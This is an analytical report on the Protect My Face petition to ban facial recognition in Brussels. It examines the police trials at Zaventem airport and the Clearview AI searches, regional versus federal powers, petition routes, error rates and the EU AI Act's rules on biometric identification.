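# Protect My Face: the campaign to ban facial recognition in Brussels

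## Facial recognition in Brussels and who can ban it

Protect My Face is a Belgian campaign against facial recognition, software that turns a face in an image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Eight Brussels organisations launched it in March 2023 with a petition to the Brussels Parliament, the assembly of the Brussels-Capital Region. They wanted to ban the technology in public places and its use to identify people, and they asked the parliament for a hearing.

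*Protect My Face* (2023), by the European digital rights network EDRi, supported the petition and cited police trials of facial recognition at Brussels Airport in 2017 and 2019 and police searches with the American application Clearview AI. The federal supervisor of police data found that the police had no legal basis for either. But the airport is outside the Region and a federal detective unit made the searches, so both are awkward examples to put before a regional parliament. What that parliament could ban depends on how the technology works, who runs the cameras and which level of government makes the rules.

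### How a camera image becomes a match

Software first searches each camera frame for faces and cuts them out. This step, called detection, doesn't identify anyone. The software then measures each face's features and converts them into a string of numbers called a template. In its February 2022 report on Clearview, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière (COC), the federal police data supervisor, wrote that biometric processing starts with this second step, before any comparison. A system can therefore break the law even if it never compares the faces it captures with anything.

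The software then compares the new template with each stored one and scores how closely they resemble each other. Any score above a set threshold produces an alert, or "hit". The COC calls a hit a "match" only after a police officer has confirmed it. Belgian data protection law requires this human check unless a statute expressly provides otherwise and includes safeguards.

Lowering the match threshold helps the software catch more wanted people but also produces more false alerts. This trade-off is worse in crowds. If the software wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand and 50,000 people cross a station hall in a day, officers receive about 50 false alerts. Even if it also catches all five wanted people in that crowd, ten in eleven alerts are wrong.

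The campaign targeted identification, which compares one face with many stored faces to find out who someone is. Verification checks a claimed identity against one stored face, as when a border gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. It does not need a central database, since the template can be stored on the document itself. People also usually know when they are being verified, while someone crossing a square under a police camera may not know they are being identified.

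Identification can run in real time, as the camera films, or retrospectively, on recorded images. The COC also distinguishes between untargeted and targeted searches. In an untargeted search, the police compare everyone who passes with a list of wanted or missing people. In a targeted search, they start from a picture of one suspect or victim and look for that face in a large collection of images. The airport system was used for untargeted searches and Clearview for targeted ones, so the two cases raise rather different worries.

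### The trials at Brussels Airport

Early in 2017, the company that runs Brussels Airport, at Zaventem, bought facial recognition software for the airport police, a unit of the federal police. The police tried it on four cameras. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software took a snapshot of each face that came into view and compared it with blacklists the police had drawn up. Skin colour, glasses, moustaches and beards caused many false matches, and the police partly disconnected the system in March 2017. The report gives neither an error rate nor the number of travellers whose faces the cameras captured.

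The COC did not know about this until July 2019, when Marc De Mesmaeker, the head of the federal police, told the Flemish weekly Knack about facial recognition at the airport. He said the operator and the unions had agreed to it. The COC immediately asked for details and inspected the site on 9 August.

Accounts of what the inspectors found differ slightly. Teterina's master's thesis, *La reconnaissance faciale dans l'espace public* (2023), draws on the COC's interim report. According to Teterina, the system was still capturing and storing travellers' biometric data but no longer comparing them with the blacklists. Ragazzi and colleagues also report the capture but do not make clear whether the matching had stopped. If Teterina is right, the "2019 trial" was largely left over from the 2017 one, and the relaunch De Mesmaeker had advertised had not yet begun.

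De Mesmaeker argued that the law on policing already let officers fit any camera with intelligent technology. The police told The Brussels Times that they needed no change in the law and planned to work without a database. The COC doubted that the policing law covered a mere test. Even if it did, the law defined a "smart camera" without specifying when or under what conditions police could use one to recognise faces. Legislators had provided for only one technical database, for number plates.

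The promise to do without a database also proved false on inspection. The snapshots existed for only a fraction of a second, but Ragazzi and colleagues explain that even this amounted to a biometric database under the law. That seems hard to avoid, since identification needs something stored to compare a face with. The COC ordered the police to stop.

### The Clearview AI searches

Clearview works without a camera network. An investigator uploads a photograph, and the application compares every face in it with a database the company built from news sites, social media and other public web pages. It then returns matching or similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. At the time of the COC's inquiry, the company said the database held more than ten billion images.

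Belgian federal detectives first used the application in October 2019, at a meeting in The Hague that Europol, the EU's police agency, held for investigators to identify victims of child sexual abuse. Participants received trial licences. Three members of the federal judicial police opened accounts and kept using the application after the meeting on images from an American centre for missing and exploited children. They also tried it on photographs of themselves and colleagues.

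Clearview counted 78 searches, the last on 10 February 2020. The news site BuzzFeed had reported between 100 and 500. The COC has no authority over Clearview, and the police had logged nothing in their own databases, so it could not check either figure and had to take the officers' word that no search had produced a useful lead.

The judicial police's silence angered the COC most. In March 2020 the COC had asked whether any Belgian police service was using facial recognition, and it was told in May that the federal police knew of none. Yet the unit's management had been informed of such use in writing on 7 November 2019. The truth came out only after BuzzFeed's report of August 2021 and a second round of questions. De Mesmaeker attributed the silence to a series of circumstances and saw no real wish to conceal.

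The COC found that a general clause on biometric data in the policing act was too vague to support this kind of facial recognition. It also found no legal basis for giving police photographs to a private company, let alone one outside the EU. The police did not contest this second finding. As far as the COC could tell, they had also not carried out the compulsory assessment of the risks to the people in the photographs, some of whom were abused children.

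The COC ordered the federal police to demand that Clearview delete the photographs and templates, with proof due within two months, and warned that any future use of Clearview or a similar application would be unlawful. On 9 March 2022, Frank Schuermans of the COC told the Chamber of Representatives, the federal lower house, that the police had to try, but that Clearview might refuse and the COC could go no further. The police then had about a month left to comply, according to Chanson's record for the committee, *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (2022). It remains unclear whether Clearview deleted anything.

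EDRi wrote that these searches took place "despite a warning" from the supervisor. The COC's warning about Clearview came two years after the last known search, so the phrase is accurate only if it refers to the airport case.

### The cameras in the Region

No single body owns the whole Brussels camera network. Municipalities own many of the street cameras, and the transport company STIB and other public bodies have their own. VRT NWS's *Brussels* gives an older count of 1,365 cameras in public spaces, excluding private cameras and those on public transport. The present figure is surely higher. The number in metro stations alone rose by 60% in ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *60% rise in surveillance cameras in Brussels metro stations in ten years*.

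Access to the footage matters more than ownership of the cameras. The images travel over optical fibre belonging either to the Region's six police zones or to IRISnet, a network set up by the Region with the telecoms company Orange. *Vidéosurveillance à Bruxelles*, a dossier on civil liberties, reports that they go to the control room of each police zone, where officers watch a wall of screens, and to safe.brussels, the Region's security body. Safe.brussels runs the regional crisis centre and a platform on which STIB, the Port of Brussels and others share images. Most police zones were at first reluctant to put their footage on the platform, as The Brussels Times reported in *Brussels police zones resist sharing CCTV footage on common security platform*.

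Police access has widened since. A September 2025 agreement with the national railway company gave police live images from stations, where they previously had to request recordings after an incident, according to Belga News Agency's *Police given access to live CCTV footage from stations*. The federal interior minister, Bernard Quintin, then announced that police would have live access to STIB's cameras by the end of 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *Police in Brussels will soon have live access to CCTV*. It is hard to tell how new this access would be, since the same newspaper's article on metro cameras had already said the police zones had direct access through the regional platform.

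Automated image analysis is already used in Brussels to read number plates. In November 2025 the authorities connected 450 Brussels cameras to the national police system for number-plate recognition and gave all six police zones access to their live data. Brussels was the first region to make this link. The cameras had originally been used for the low-emission zone and average speed checks (newmobility.news, *Brussels ANPR cameras first to be linked to federal police network*, 2025). The change illustrates campaigners' concern that cameras installed for one purpose can later be used for another.

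There is no comparable public record of facial recognition on the Brussels network in 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that it wasn't used, because the supervisor itself learned about Zaventem from a magazine, and about Clearview from a news site after the police had denied it. Introducing facial recognition might not require new cameras. Ragazzi and colleagues found that Kortrijk, in Flanders, already had a system capable of it in 2021, but the city had left it switched off because it lacked legal permission.

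### Who controls what

The rules on police and cameras are federal. The Chamber legislates on policing, including the "smart camera" provisions that De Mesmaeker relied on, and the COC supervises police data throughout the country. A separate federal act of 2007 covers cameras outside policing. According to Teterina's account of the law in 2023, that act allowed smart cameras linked to files of personal data only to recognise number plates. A municipality or transport company that matched passengers' faces against a list would already have been breaking federal law, whatever the Brussels Parliament did.

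Under an ordinance (a binding law of the Brussels Parliament) of 28 May 2015, safe.brussels coordinates regional prevention and security policy, and it manages shared technical systems for municipalities, police zones and regional services, according to safe.brussels' *Technological support*. It also prepares the Region's overall security and prevention plan. It is not a police force, and coordinating a police zone is not the same as deciding which investigative methods its officers may use.

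The 19 municipalities choose and pay for much of the equipment in their streets, and the 2007 act lets them use number-plate cameras to enforce parking rules. Quintin also allotted Brussels €7.5 million in federal money for cameras, including €3 million for the police zone covering the City of Brussels and Ixelles, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels receives €7.5 million for surveillance cameras*. If the region stopped paying for some kinds of camera, municipalities and police zones could therefore still buy them.

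### Could an ordinance have stopped either case?

Ordinances of the Brussels Parliament do not apply at Zaventem airport, which lies in Flemish Brabant. Even if the airport were in the Brussels Region, an ordinance banning facial recognition would have had little effect there, because the users were federal police who claimed to be acting under a federal law.

A ban on facial recognition "in public places" would have missed the police's use of Clearview, more because of the kind of search than where it took place. Officers first used the application in The Hague, on photographs they already held, and the matching took place on an American company's system. No Brussels camera was involved. The petition's wider wording, which also included identification, covers what the detectives did, but the Region has no power to tell federal detectives how to investigate child abuse.

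On the COC's reading, both practices were already illegal and the police went ahead anyway, which also makes it harder for the campaign to use these cases as evidence that another ban would help. An explicit ban still seems likely to have made some difference at Zaventem, where De Mesmaeker relied on a poor argument based on the vagueness of "smart camera". The ban would have removed that argument, but only the Chamber or the EU, whose AI Act now regulates part of the field, could have enacted it.

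A regional ban could still bind the Region's own bodies. The Brussels Parliament could plausibly forbid safe.brussels from running face-matching software on the shared platform, and forbid STIB and the Port of Brussels from buying it or supplying images for it. It could attach the same condition to regional subsidies for municipal cameras. As long as federal law also rules out these uses, the ban would mostly duplicate it. The ban would matter more if the Chamber later relaxed the federal rules, because the Region would then have its own reason to keep the software off its systems.

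It is much less certain how far that would constrain the police. The police zones have their own fibre and control rooms, and once they lawfully receive a live feed, they could run the analysis themselves to the extent federal law then permits. The Region might try to make access to its platform conditional on the zones not doing so. It is unclear whether a regional ordinance can impose such a condition on a police zone, and a court could well decide that only the federal legislator has that power.

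## The petition and the groups behind it

EDRi announced Protect My Face on 29 March 2023 and described the eight organisations behind it as Brussels groups working on human rights and against surveillance. It named two of them: the Ligue des droits humains (LDH), the French-speaking Belgian human rights league, and the Liga voor Mensenrechten, its Dutch-speaking counterpart. Both had campaigned with EDRi for years for a European ban, the Liga as a member of the network and LDH as a partner. *Facial recognition and AI get the evil eye from community groups*, an article on the petition in the trade publication Biometric Update, mentions only LDH. Neither account names the other six groups, so it is hard to tell how broad the coalition was.

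LDH already knew many of the deputies it wanted to persuade. In May 2022 it had presented its annual report on human rights in Belgium to the assembly of the Brussels Parliament's French-speaking members (minutes in Parlement francophone bruxellois, *Commission plénière du vendredi 13 mai 2022*, 2022).

### What the petition asked for

The organisations wanted a hearing and a ban on facial recognition "in public places and for identification purposes", in EDRi's words. They filed the petition with the regional parliament, which cannot change the policing act. Biometric Update wrongly reported that they had filed it with "Belgium's Parliament".

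The two accounts also differ on who the ban would apply to. Biometric Update describes a ban on identification "by authorities", while EDRi mentions no particular user. EDRi's wording would cover a supermarket that compares its customers with photographs of suspected shoplifters, because the purpose is identification. Biometric Update's wording would cover the shop only if a supermarket counts as a public place. The sentences Biometric Update quotes from the petition are all about the authorities, so private use was probably a secondary concern.

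The second half of the demand covers retrospective searches, since a detective who runs last week's street footage through face-matching software is trying to identify someone, even from an office. It doesn't cover unlocking a phone, which is verification. Read literally, though, the first half would stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces on a tram. The organisations are very unlikely to have meant that, and an ordinance would need an exception for it.

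A larger gap in the petition's demand is software that analyses people without identifying them. That same spring, French legislators were debating a bill for the 2024 Paris Olympics that allowed artificial intelligence to analyse camera images of crowds but expressly excluded facial recognition. Members of the European Parliament still opposed it as mass surveillance. Protect My Face's demand, as both accounts give it, would not have stopped a similar scheme in Brussels.

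The organisations also wrote that no law governed the authorities' use of facial recognition. The COC concluded from much the same gap in the law that the police could not use it. The petition's complaint about unclear law is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the police were free to use facial recognition as they liked.

### A thousand signatures for a hearing

The Belgian constitution lets anyone petition a public authority, but the authority need not reply or hear the petitioners. In July 2016 the Brussels Parliament passed an ordinance giving a petition's authors the right to a hearing if 5,000 residents of the Region aged 16 or over had signed. It cut the threshold to 1,000 in December 2019, according to *Les commissions délibératives entre parlementaires et citoyens tirés au sort* (Vrydagh, Bottin and colleagues, 2021). That threshold still seems to have applied in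 March 2023.

The Brussels Parliament made it easier to get a hearing than any other Belgian parliament, requiring only 1,000 signatures. That is about 0.08% of the region's roughly 1.2 million people, not 0.008% as Vrydagh and colleagues state. The Flemish Parliament requires 15,000 signatures, or 0.22% of its population. The Brussels deputies had some reason to lower the threshold, since they had reportedly received only three petitions between 2001 and 2016.

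The demand for a hearing was almost sure to succeed once 1,000 residents had signed. EDRi and Biometric Update, both writing around the time of the launch, give no signature count.

Belgium's regional parliaments have no separate petitions committee. Their president or bureau usually sends a petition straight to the committee that handles its subject, a federal deputy explains in *Échange de vues sur le rôle de la commission des Pétitions* (Lanjri, 2026), a report for the Chamber. That committee can discuss the substance, take note of the petition, pass it on to another committee, an ombudsman or the government, or close the file. Petitioners with enough signatures can insist on speaking, but there is no sign that they can force a vote.

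The first group to use the right, four residents with 5,000 signatures, found this out in 2020. They wanted the Region to declare itself outside CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, and to consult the population about it. The committee on European affairs heard them on 5 March. Almost seven months later the parliament had decided nothing, according to *5000 citoyens au Parlement bruxellois contre le CETA* (Franck, 2020), published by an organisation that campaigns on trade. One of the four, Kristien Pottie, recalled an embarrassed deputy telling them there was little choice because it was too late to stop the treaty.

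In October of that year the same parliament passed a resolution against the EU's planned agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. Franck attributes this to the balance of parties. The resolution asked the regional government to officially tell the federal government that it opposed the agreement. Deputies could pass a similar resolution on police facial recognition. But the Region could attach conditions to letting the federal government sign the trade agreement on its behalf, and it has no comparable leverage over the policing act.

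### The other routes

The organisations could also have proposed a deliberative committee in the same parliament, petitioned the Chamber, or tried again at European level, and the thresholds for these options differ greatly.

| Route | Signatures needed | What the campaigners get |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to the Brussels Parliament | 1,000 residents of the Region aged 16 or over | A hearing |
| Proposal for a deliberative committee | 1,000 residents of the Region aged 16 or over; the first 100 put the proposal online | A vote on whether to set up the committee |
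| Petition to the Chamber | 25,000 residents of Belgium aged 16 or over, including 14,500 in Flanders, 8,000 in Wallonia and 2,500 in Brussels | A hearing |
| European Citizens' Initiative | One million EU citizens from at least seven countries, within a year | A response from the European Commission |

A deliberative committee consists of 45 residents, drawn by lot, and 15 deputies. The residents cast an advisory vote on each recommendation, and deputies who go against a majority of them must explain why. The parliamentary committee responsible for the subject then has six months to respond. Petitioners get much less than this after a hearing. Residents were also making few proposals, so a well-organised coalition might have been welcome. A week before EDRi announced the campaign, deputies in the sister French-speaking assembly discussed how to encourage more proposals (Tahar, 2023, *Proposition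 de modification du règlement*).

It would have faced several obstacles, though. Vrydagh and colleagues explain that a proposal must concern a regional power, which is a problem for a campaign largely about the police. The parliament can reject even an admissible proposal if it gives reasons. It also cannot start a deliberative committee in the nine months before a regional election. The next election was due in June 2024, so the committee would have had to start by about early September 2023.

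The biggest difficulty is probably the form of the question. A proposal cannot be a yes-or-no question, which rules out "Should Brussels ban facial recognition?" The Parlement francophone bruxellois (2023) lists 5G among the subjects of the first five deliberative committees, and participants in that committee had to say *how* they wanted the new mobile network introduced. A similar question about facial recognition would have suited people who want to regulate it, but many campaigners reject that framing. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, writes in *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) that it wants only a ban, not improvements to the legal framework or the design of the technology.

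The Chamber could give the organisations what they wanted from the police, but its petition rules are difficult for a Brussels campaign to meet. The regional quotas in the federal petitions act add up to exactly 25,000 signatures (Chambre des représentants, 2019), so extra signatures in Brussels cannot make up for a shortfall elsewhere. The coalition would have needed at least 22,500 signatures from outside Brussels. The Liga could have helped in Flanders, but the coalition would still have needed a national campaign and the budget to run it.

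The Chamber also seems to do little with the petitions it receives. Dominiek Sneppe, who chairs its petitions committee, told colleagues in January 2026 that the standing committees had not yet dealt with any. She said the regional parliaments followed up on petitions more regularly. Lanjri doubted that copying their procedure would help, and suspected that federal deputies did not think petitions important enough. Another deputy, Dimitri Legasse, remembered when petitions did appear on committee agendas, though even then they did not always lead to anything.

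Collecting signatures has apparently also become harder. In an undated press release, *Protestation contre l'amendement de la loi sur les pétitions*, the direct-democracy group Meer Democratie objects to a change that seems to force campaigners to use the Chamber's website instead of their own online forms.

EDRi and its partners had already launched a European Citizens' Initiative against biometric mass surveillance, called Reclaim Your Face. They began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021, hoping to influence the artificial intelligence law that the Commission was due to propose that year, according to Reuters' *EU civil rights groups want ban on biometric surveillance* (2021). In an open letter of 10 May 2022, almost fifteen months later, Reclaim Your Face counted "over 70,000 EU citizens" behind it, about 7% of its target of one million. The collection has since closed, as AlgorithmWatch's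 *Reclaim Your Face* notes. It probably missed the target, since it still needed about 930,000 signatures at the time of the letter.

The signature count may understate the campaign's influence. The same letter listed an Italian moratorium on public facial recognition, a German coalition promise to seek an EU-wide ban, a Portuguese surveillance bill that its sponsors had dropped, and a moratorium under discussion in the Belgian Parliament. It is unclear how much of this was due to Reclaim Your Face, but campaigners could reasonably conclude that they did not need a million signatures to get politicians' attention.

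Petitioning at the regional level made sense. A thousand signatures was a realistic target for eight organisations, and reaching it guaranteed a hearing in a city where the EU institutions and much of the international press are based. EDRi called the petition a "first step", which seems about right. However, the regional deputies who would hear it had little power over the police. A thousand signatures are also very weak evidence of what the other 99.9% of the population thinks, so deputies who disagreed could easily listen politely and take no further action.

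### Anonymity and protest

The organisations mainly argued that facial recognition in the streets would make people "permanently identifiable and monitored". Who the software can identify depends on which photographs it compares faces with. If the police load 500 photographs of wanted people, the software cannot identify anyone else in the crowd, although it still has to measure everyone's face to rule them out. If they connect the same cameras to a database of identity-card photographs, it could identify almost every resident.

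The petition's warning about a power to identify the whole population applies only to the larger database. But the police could switch databases without changing the cameras, and passers-by would see no difference. Rosamunde Van Brakel, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, worries about a similar expansion. She argues in *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces* that once national law allows real-time searches for terrorists or wanted drug traffickers, the authorities can install the infrastructure widely, even if they may use it only under specific conditions.

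The petition also warned of data breaches. People can change a stolen password but not their faces, so a leak of facial templates does lasting damage. This risk is a stronger objection to large permanent databases than to software that deletes non-matching templates within a fraction of a second.

EDRi expected surveillance to deter people from demonstrating. Governments do want to use facial recognition on demonstrators. In autumn 2026, the French justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that it would help identify participants in the protest movement then under way, according to La Quadrature du Net. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* describes how thousands of people marched at Budapest Pride in Hungary despite the threat of facial recognition.

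The Budapest turnout is poor evidence either way. The threat did not keep everyone away, but nobody can count the people who stayed at home, and it may have brought out supporters who would not otherwise have come. The threat seems likely to deter people with a lot to lose, such as those without residence papers or those who have not told their families that they are gay, but how many is unknown.

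### Errors, and who bears them

The number of false alerts depends on the length of the police's list as well as the size of the crowd, because the software compares every passer-by with every photograph on the list. If a system wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, a list of 1,000 photographs would produce a false alert for about one innocent passer-by in 1,000, or about 100 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. With 10,000 photographs on the list, the same crowd would produce nearly 1,000.

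Real systems can do much better than this. Rahouadj (2026) reports in *Reconnaissance faciale* that British police scanned about 500,000 faces during a six-month live trial and received a single alert, which was false. At that rate, a crowd of 100,000 would produce a false alert about one time in five. One alert is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be some five times higher, but even that would be low. On this evidence, the petition's warning about errors looks overstated for live cameras with a strict match threshold.

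The trial is more embarrassing for the police in another respect, because they scanned half a million faces and found nobody. Perhaps no wanted person walked past, or perhaps the threshold was so strict that the software missed those who did. It is impossible to tell which from the number of alerts alone, so the trial shows that the police can avoid false alerts, but not that they can do so and still catch people.

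Average error rates can also hide large differences between groups. In December 2025 the British Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that police use for retrospective searches of their national database. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database wrongly returned a candidate. At a low match threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. These results concern one product at one setting and do not carry over directly to live cameras or to whatever software Brussels might buy. But they are recent, so it is hard to attribute a gap of more than a hundredfold to older technology.

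Much smaller gaps would still matter in a crowd. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 people scanned belong to a group with a false-alert rate of 0.1%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.01%. The software would produce about 28 false alerts, and 20 of them would be for members of that group, who make up one-fifth of the crowd. The overall false-alert rate would be under 0.03%, so a supplier could truthfully advertise accuracy above 99.9%.

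Facial recognition can discriminate even if the software never makes a mistake, because the police decide where to put the cameras and whose photographs to put on the list. If they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, residents there will face more checks. EDRi named racialised, queer and homeless people as especially exposed, but gave no figures for Brussels in its announcement.

Better facial recognition software weakens the argument about errors and, if it treats groups equally, part of the argument about discrimination. It also makes tracking more reliable, which strengthens the argument about anonymity. A deputy worried mainly about false alerts could reasonably answer the petition with accuracy standards and independent testing. Only deputies who accepted the argument about anonymity, or doubted that the police would use even accurate software fairly, would have a reason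 to vote for the ban itself.

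## The hearing and what the Brussels Parliament did next

It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Searches in French and Dutch found no committee report of it, no account by LDH and no article in the Brussels press. The date, the committee, the campaign's speakers, any other speakers and the party groups' responses are therefore also unknown. The searches also found no regional draft ordinance or resolution on facial recognition, no vote and no answer from a regional minister. They did not cover the parliament's petition pages or all of its committee records, which may well contain a record of a hearing or even a vote.

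A proposed resolution for a three-year moratorium on facial recognition comes from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2020), not the Brussels Parliament. Its sponsors tabled it almost three years before the petition, so it was not a response to the campaign's request.

LDH and the Liga voor Mensenrechten evidently did not think the matter settled. Shortly before 2 February 2025, when the first prohibitions in the EU's AI Act took effect, they called for a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *'Unacceptable risk'*. This demand covered the whole country but was otherwise narrower than the petition, whose wording also covered retrospective searches. The two leagues could have made the same call after a refusal, a hearing with no follow-up, or a regional resolution that left federal law unchanged.

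### The 2024 election

The campaign began just over 14 months before the regional election of June 2024, after which the parties took a long time to form a government. The Brussels Parliament's record of a committee meeting on 8 April 2025 still lists Rudi Vervoort, who had led the government before the election, as minister-president. By March 2026 Boris Dilliès was minister-president and was also in charge of prevention and security.

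Committees kept meeting during the delay, so the delay alone did not stop deputies from hearing petitioners. The delay probably made it harder to get a commitment from the government, because a caretaker government is supposed to handle only current business. It is unclear whether a text on facial recognition was pending before the election, and therefore whether the election ended one.

Ismail Luahabi, a deputy for the liberal MR, told the home affairs committee in March 2026 that the new government had promised a strategy combining repression and prevention. The prosecutors, the police zones and safe.brussels were to work on it together. Such a strategy might or might not include facial recognition. The coalition agreement may be more specific, but the research for this report did not cover it.

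### The argument about powers

The obvious objection to the petition was that the Region does not run the police. Deputies discussed the same problem about another text on 31 March 2026, according to the Brussels Parliament's *Compte rendu intégral des interpellations et des questions* (2026). Fouad Ahidar, who leads a small party named after him, asked what had become of a 2020 "ordinance" on relations between the police and residents. Bernard Clerfayt, of the French-speaking party DéFI, replied that it was a resolution, not an ordinance, because the parliament has no direct power over how the police work or are organised.

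Clerfayt did not conclude that deputies should stay out of the subject. He pointed out that the quality of police work affects life in the Region and that the municipalities help pay for the police. The campaign could have used both points, though the one about money is probably more useful, since municipal councillors sit on the councils that approve the police zones' budgets and can ask what software the money is buying. That supports lobbying the municipalities as well as, or instead of, the regional parliament. It is not known whether anyone raised the objection about powers with the campaign, or how it replied.

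### What a resolution could have achieved

The 2020 resolution gives some idea of what the campaign might have got from a similar text on facial recognition. Six years after the vote, the home affairs committee was still following up the resolution and had recently heard two associations, Bravvo and Saamo. Luahabi cited a safe.brussels report on police officers who sponsored school classes, met young people in Schaerbeek and took part in neighbourhood discussions in Anderlecht. He asked how the government would get every police zone to adopt such practices, and how it would measure any improvement.

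It is hard to tell how much of this work resulted from the resolution, which gave deputies no control over police operations. Ahidar recalled that about 800 officers had taken part in an operation on 11 June 2025 in Peterbos, a housing estate in Anderlecht, and that witnesses said five-year-old children had been searched.

A resolution on facial recognition would probably have had similar limits, and police chiefs would have had no duty to comply with it. Deputies could have asked the minister-president every year whether safe.brussels was using the software or helping the police to use it. A truthful answer would have been useful, given how the Zaventem and Clearview cases came to light. Deputies could have asked without a resolution too, but a formal position makes it harder for a minister to avoid answering.

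The parliament has since shown it is willing to oppose a federal plan. On 2 October 2026 it adopted a resolution against a bill to allow "home visits", which would let the authorities enter homes to look for people staying in Belgium illegally. Cambier (2026) reported in *Visites domiciliaires*, for the Brussels broadcaster BX1, that deputies asked the regional government to defend the inviolability of the home and fundamental rights. The green party Ecolo proposed the resolution, and the radical-left PTB and Ahidar's party co-signed it. It passed with an "alternative majority", one that differed from the governing coalition.

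A resolution on facial recognition might therefore pass even if part of the governing coalition opposed it. The comparison is limited, though, because the home-visits bill was already under examination at federal level, which gave deputies something specific and urgent to vote against. A deputy can also object to officers entering people's homes and still want better cameras in metro stations.

### Taking note, setting conditions or passing an ordinance

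The committee could have taken note of the petition, which would not have required anyone to do anything differently. The campaign would still have gained a public record of what each party said, which it could have quoted at the next election.

Conditions on regional equipment would have had more practical effect. IRISnet counts 498 number-plate cameras in its network, 23% of them defective, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels struggles with managing surveillance camera system* (2026). Another 320 cameras are still in their boxes. The authorities bought them in 2022 for Smartmove, a road-pricing scheme they later scrapped.

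Those 320 cameras would be a good place to start. If the Region gives or sells them to a municipality or a police zone, it could make the new owner agree not to use them for facial recognition. The immediate effect might be small, because cameras chosen to read number plates may take poor pictures of faces. But the government could put the same clause in later contracts for cameras better suited to facial recognition.

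The Region may have had a better opportunity in November 2025, when Brussels number-plate cameras joined the national police system. Quintin, the federal interior minister, announced the link together with the police and safe.brussels, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels becomes first region to link ANPR cameras to national police network*. If the project needed the Region's cooperation, the regional government could have asked in return for a written guarantee that the police would not run facial recognition on the images. It is unclear whether it did.

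An ordinance would have been the strongest outcome. It would have been much more secure than a minister's promise or a clause in a coalition agreement, because it would have stayed in force after a change of government until the parliament repealed or amended it. But if deputies had extended the ban to police investigations, the federal government could have asked the Constitutional Court to annul it for exceeding the Region's powers. Clerfayt's explanation of the 2020 text suggests that some deputies would have raised this problem before a vote. A ban limited to the Region's own bodies and equipment would have been easier to defend in court.

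## European and federal rules on police facial recognition

The Brussels-Capital Region can put conditions on its own cameras, but EU law and the Chamber determine what police may do with the images. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public. The term means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. The Act allows exceptions only in countries that have passed a law permitting them, which Belgium does not appear to have done.

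### How Article 5 works

The ban covers live matching and matching after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by recording a few minutes of film and searching that instead. It does not cover verification. Police may still use a database to identify someone in front of them who refuses to give a name or is too ill to do so, if other EU or national law allows it.

A country may permit live identification for these purposes:

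- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in the Act's Annex II, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it

Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape and drug trafficking, but also environmental crime. The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence, so an offence can qualify even if courts usually impose much less.

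The EU's AI Act does not by itself give any police force permission to use facial recognition. Each country can allow all, some or none of the purposes listed in the Act, and can pass stricter rules. A country that allows any of them must set out in law how police apply for permission, who supervises them and which offences qualify. *Proposition de loi insérant un nouvel article dans le Code d'instruction criminelle* (2024), a bill by Paul Van Tigchelt, then Belgium's outgoing justice minister, quotes the paragraph of the Act that gives countries this choice and seeks to make use of it.

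Suppose Belgium had such a law, and police were looking for a man who had abducted a child and might be heading for a Brussels station. They would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in an emergency they could register it afterwards. They would also need permission from a judicial or independent administrative authority, which would have to limit the search to the time, places and people strictly necessary. If there was no time to ask, they could start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the authority then refused, they would have to stop immediately and delete the data and results.

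The police would have to report the search to the data protection and market surveillance authorities. Nobody could use the software's output alone to make a decision with adverse legal effects on the man or on a passer-by who looked like him.

As Belgian law seems to stand, the police could not run this search at all, however urgent it was.

### Searches of recorded images

The ban does not cover retrospective searches. The Act classes the systems police use for them as high-risk, so police may use them subject to certain duties. Under Article 26, police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must get permission from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches, with no link to an offence, the threat of one or a missing person.

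Article 26 has a large exception, though. Police need no such permission to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. Running a still from a robbery video through a database of police photographs seems to fall under this exception, and is probably what detectives would most often want to do.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to police identification systems, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

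During the delay, a 2016 EU directive on police data restricts searches of recordings. It allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, with safeguards, and when EU or national law authorises it. The lack of a clear Belgian legal basis, which the COC identified in the Clearview case, therefore still matters.

Another part of Article 5 prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or CCTV. This fairly describes how Clearview built its database. It is less clear whether an officer who only searches such a database also breaks this rule.

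### From a moratorium to a bill allowing live use

The Chamber's first proposal, *Proposition de résolution pour la mise en place d'un moratoire* (Vanden Burre, Soors and De Smet, 2020), called in June 2020 for a three-year moratorium on facial recognition software in fixed or mobile security cameras. Vanden Burre and Soors were greens, and De Smet belonged to DéFI. The moratorium would have covered both public and private places, but because it applied to cameras, it would probably not have stopped detectives from uploading photographs to Clearview.

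The three deputies pointed to American precedents, including a Californian law that kept facial recognition software off police body cameras until 2023. They also cited a test in which an Amazon system wrongly matched members of the US Congress with people charged with crimes.

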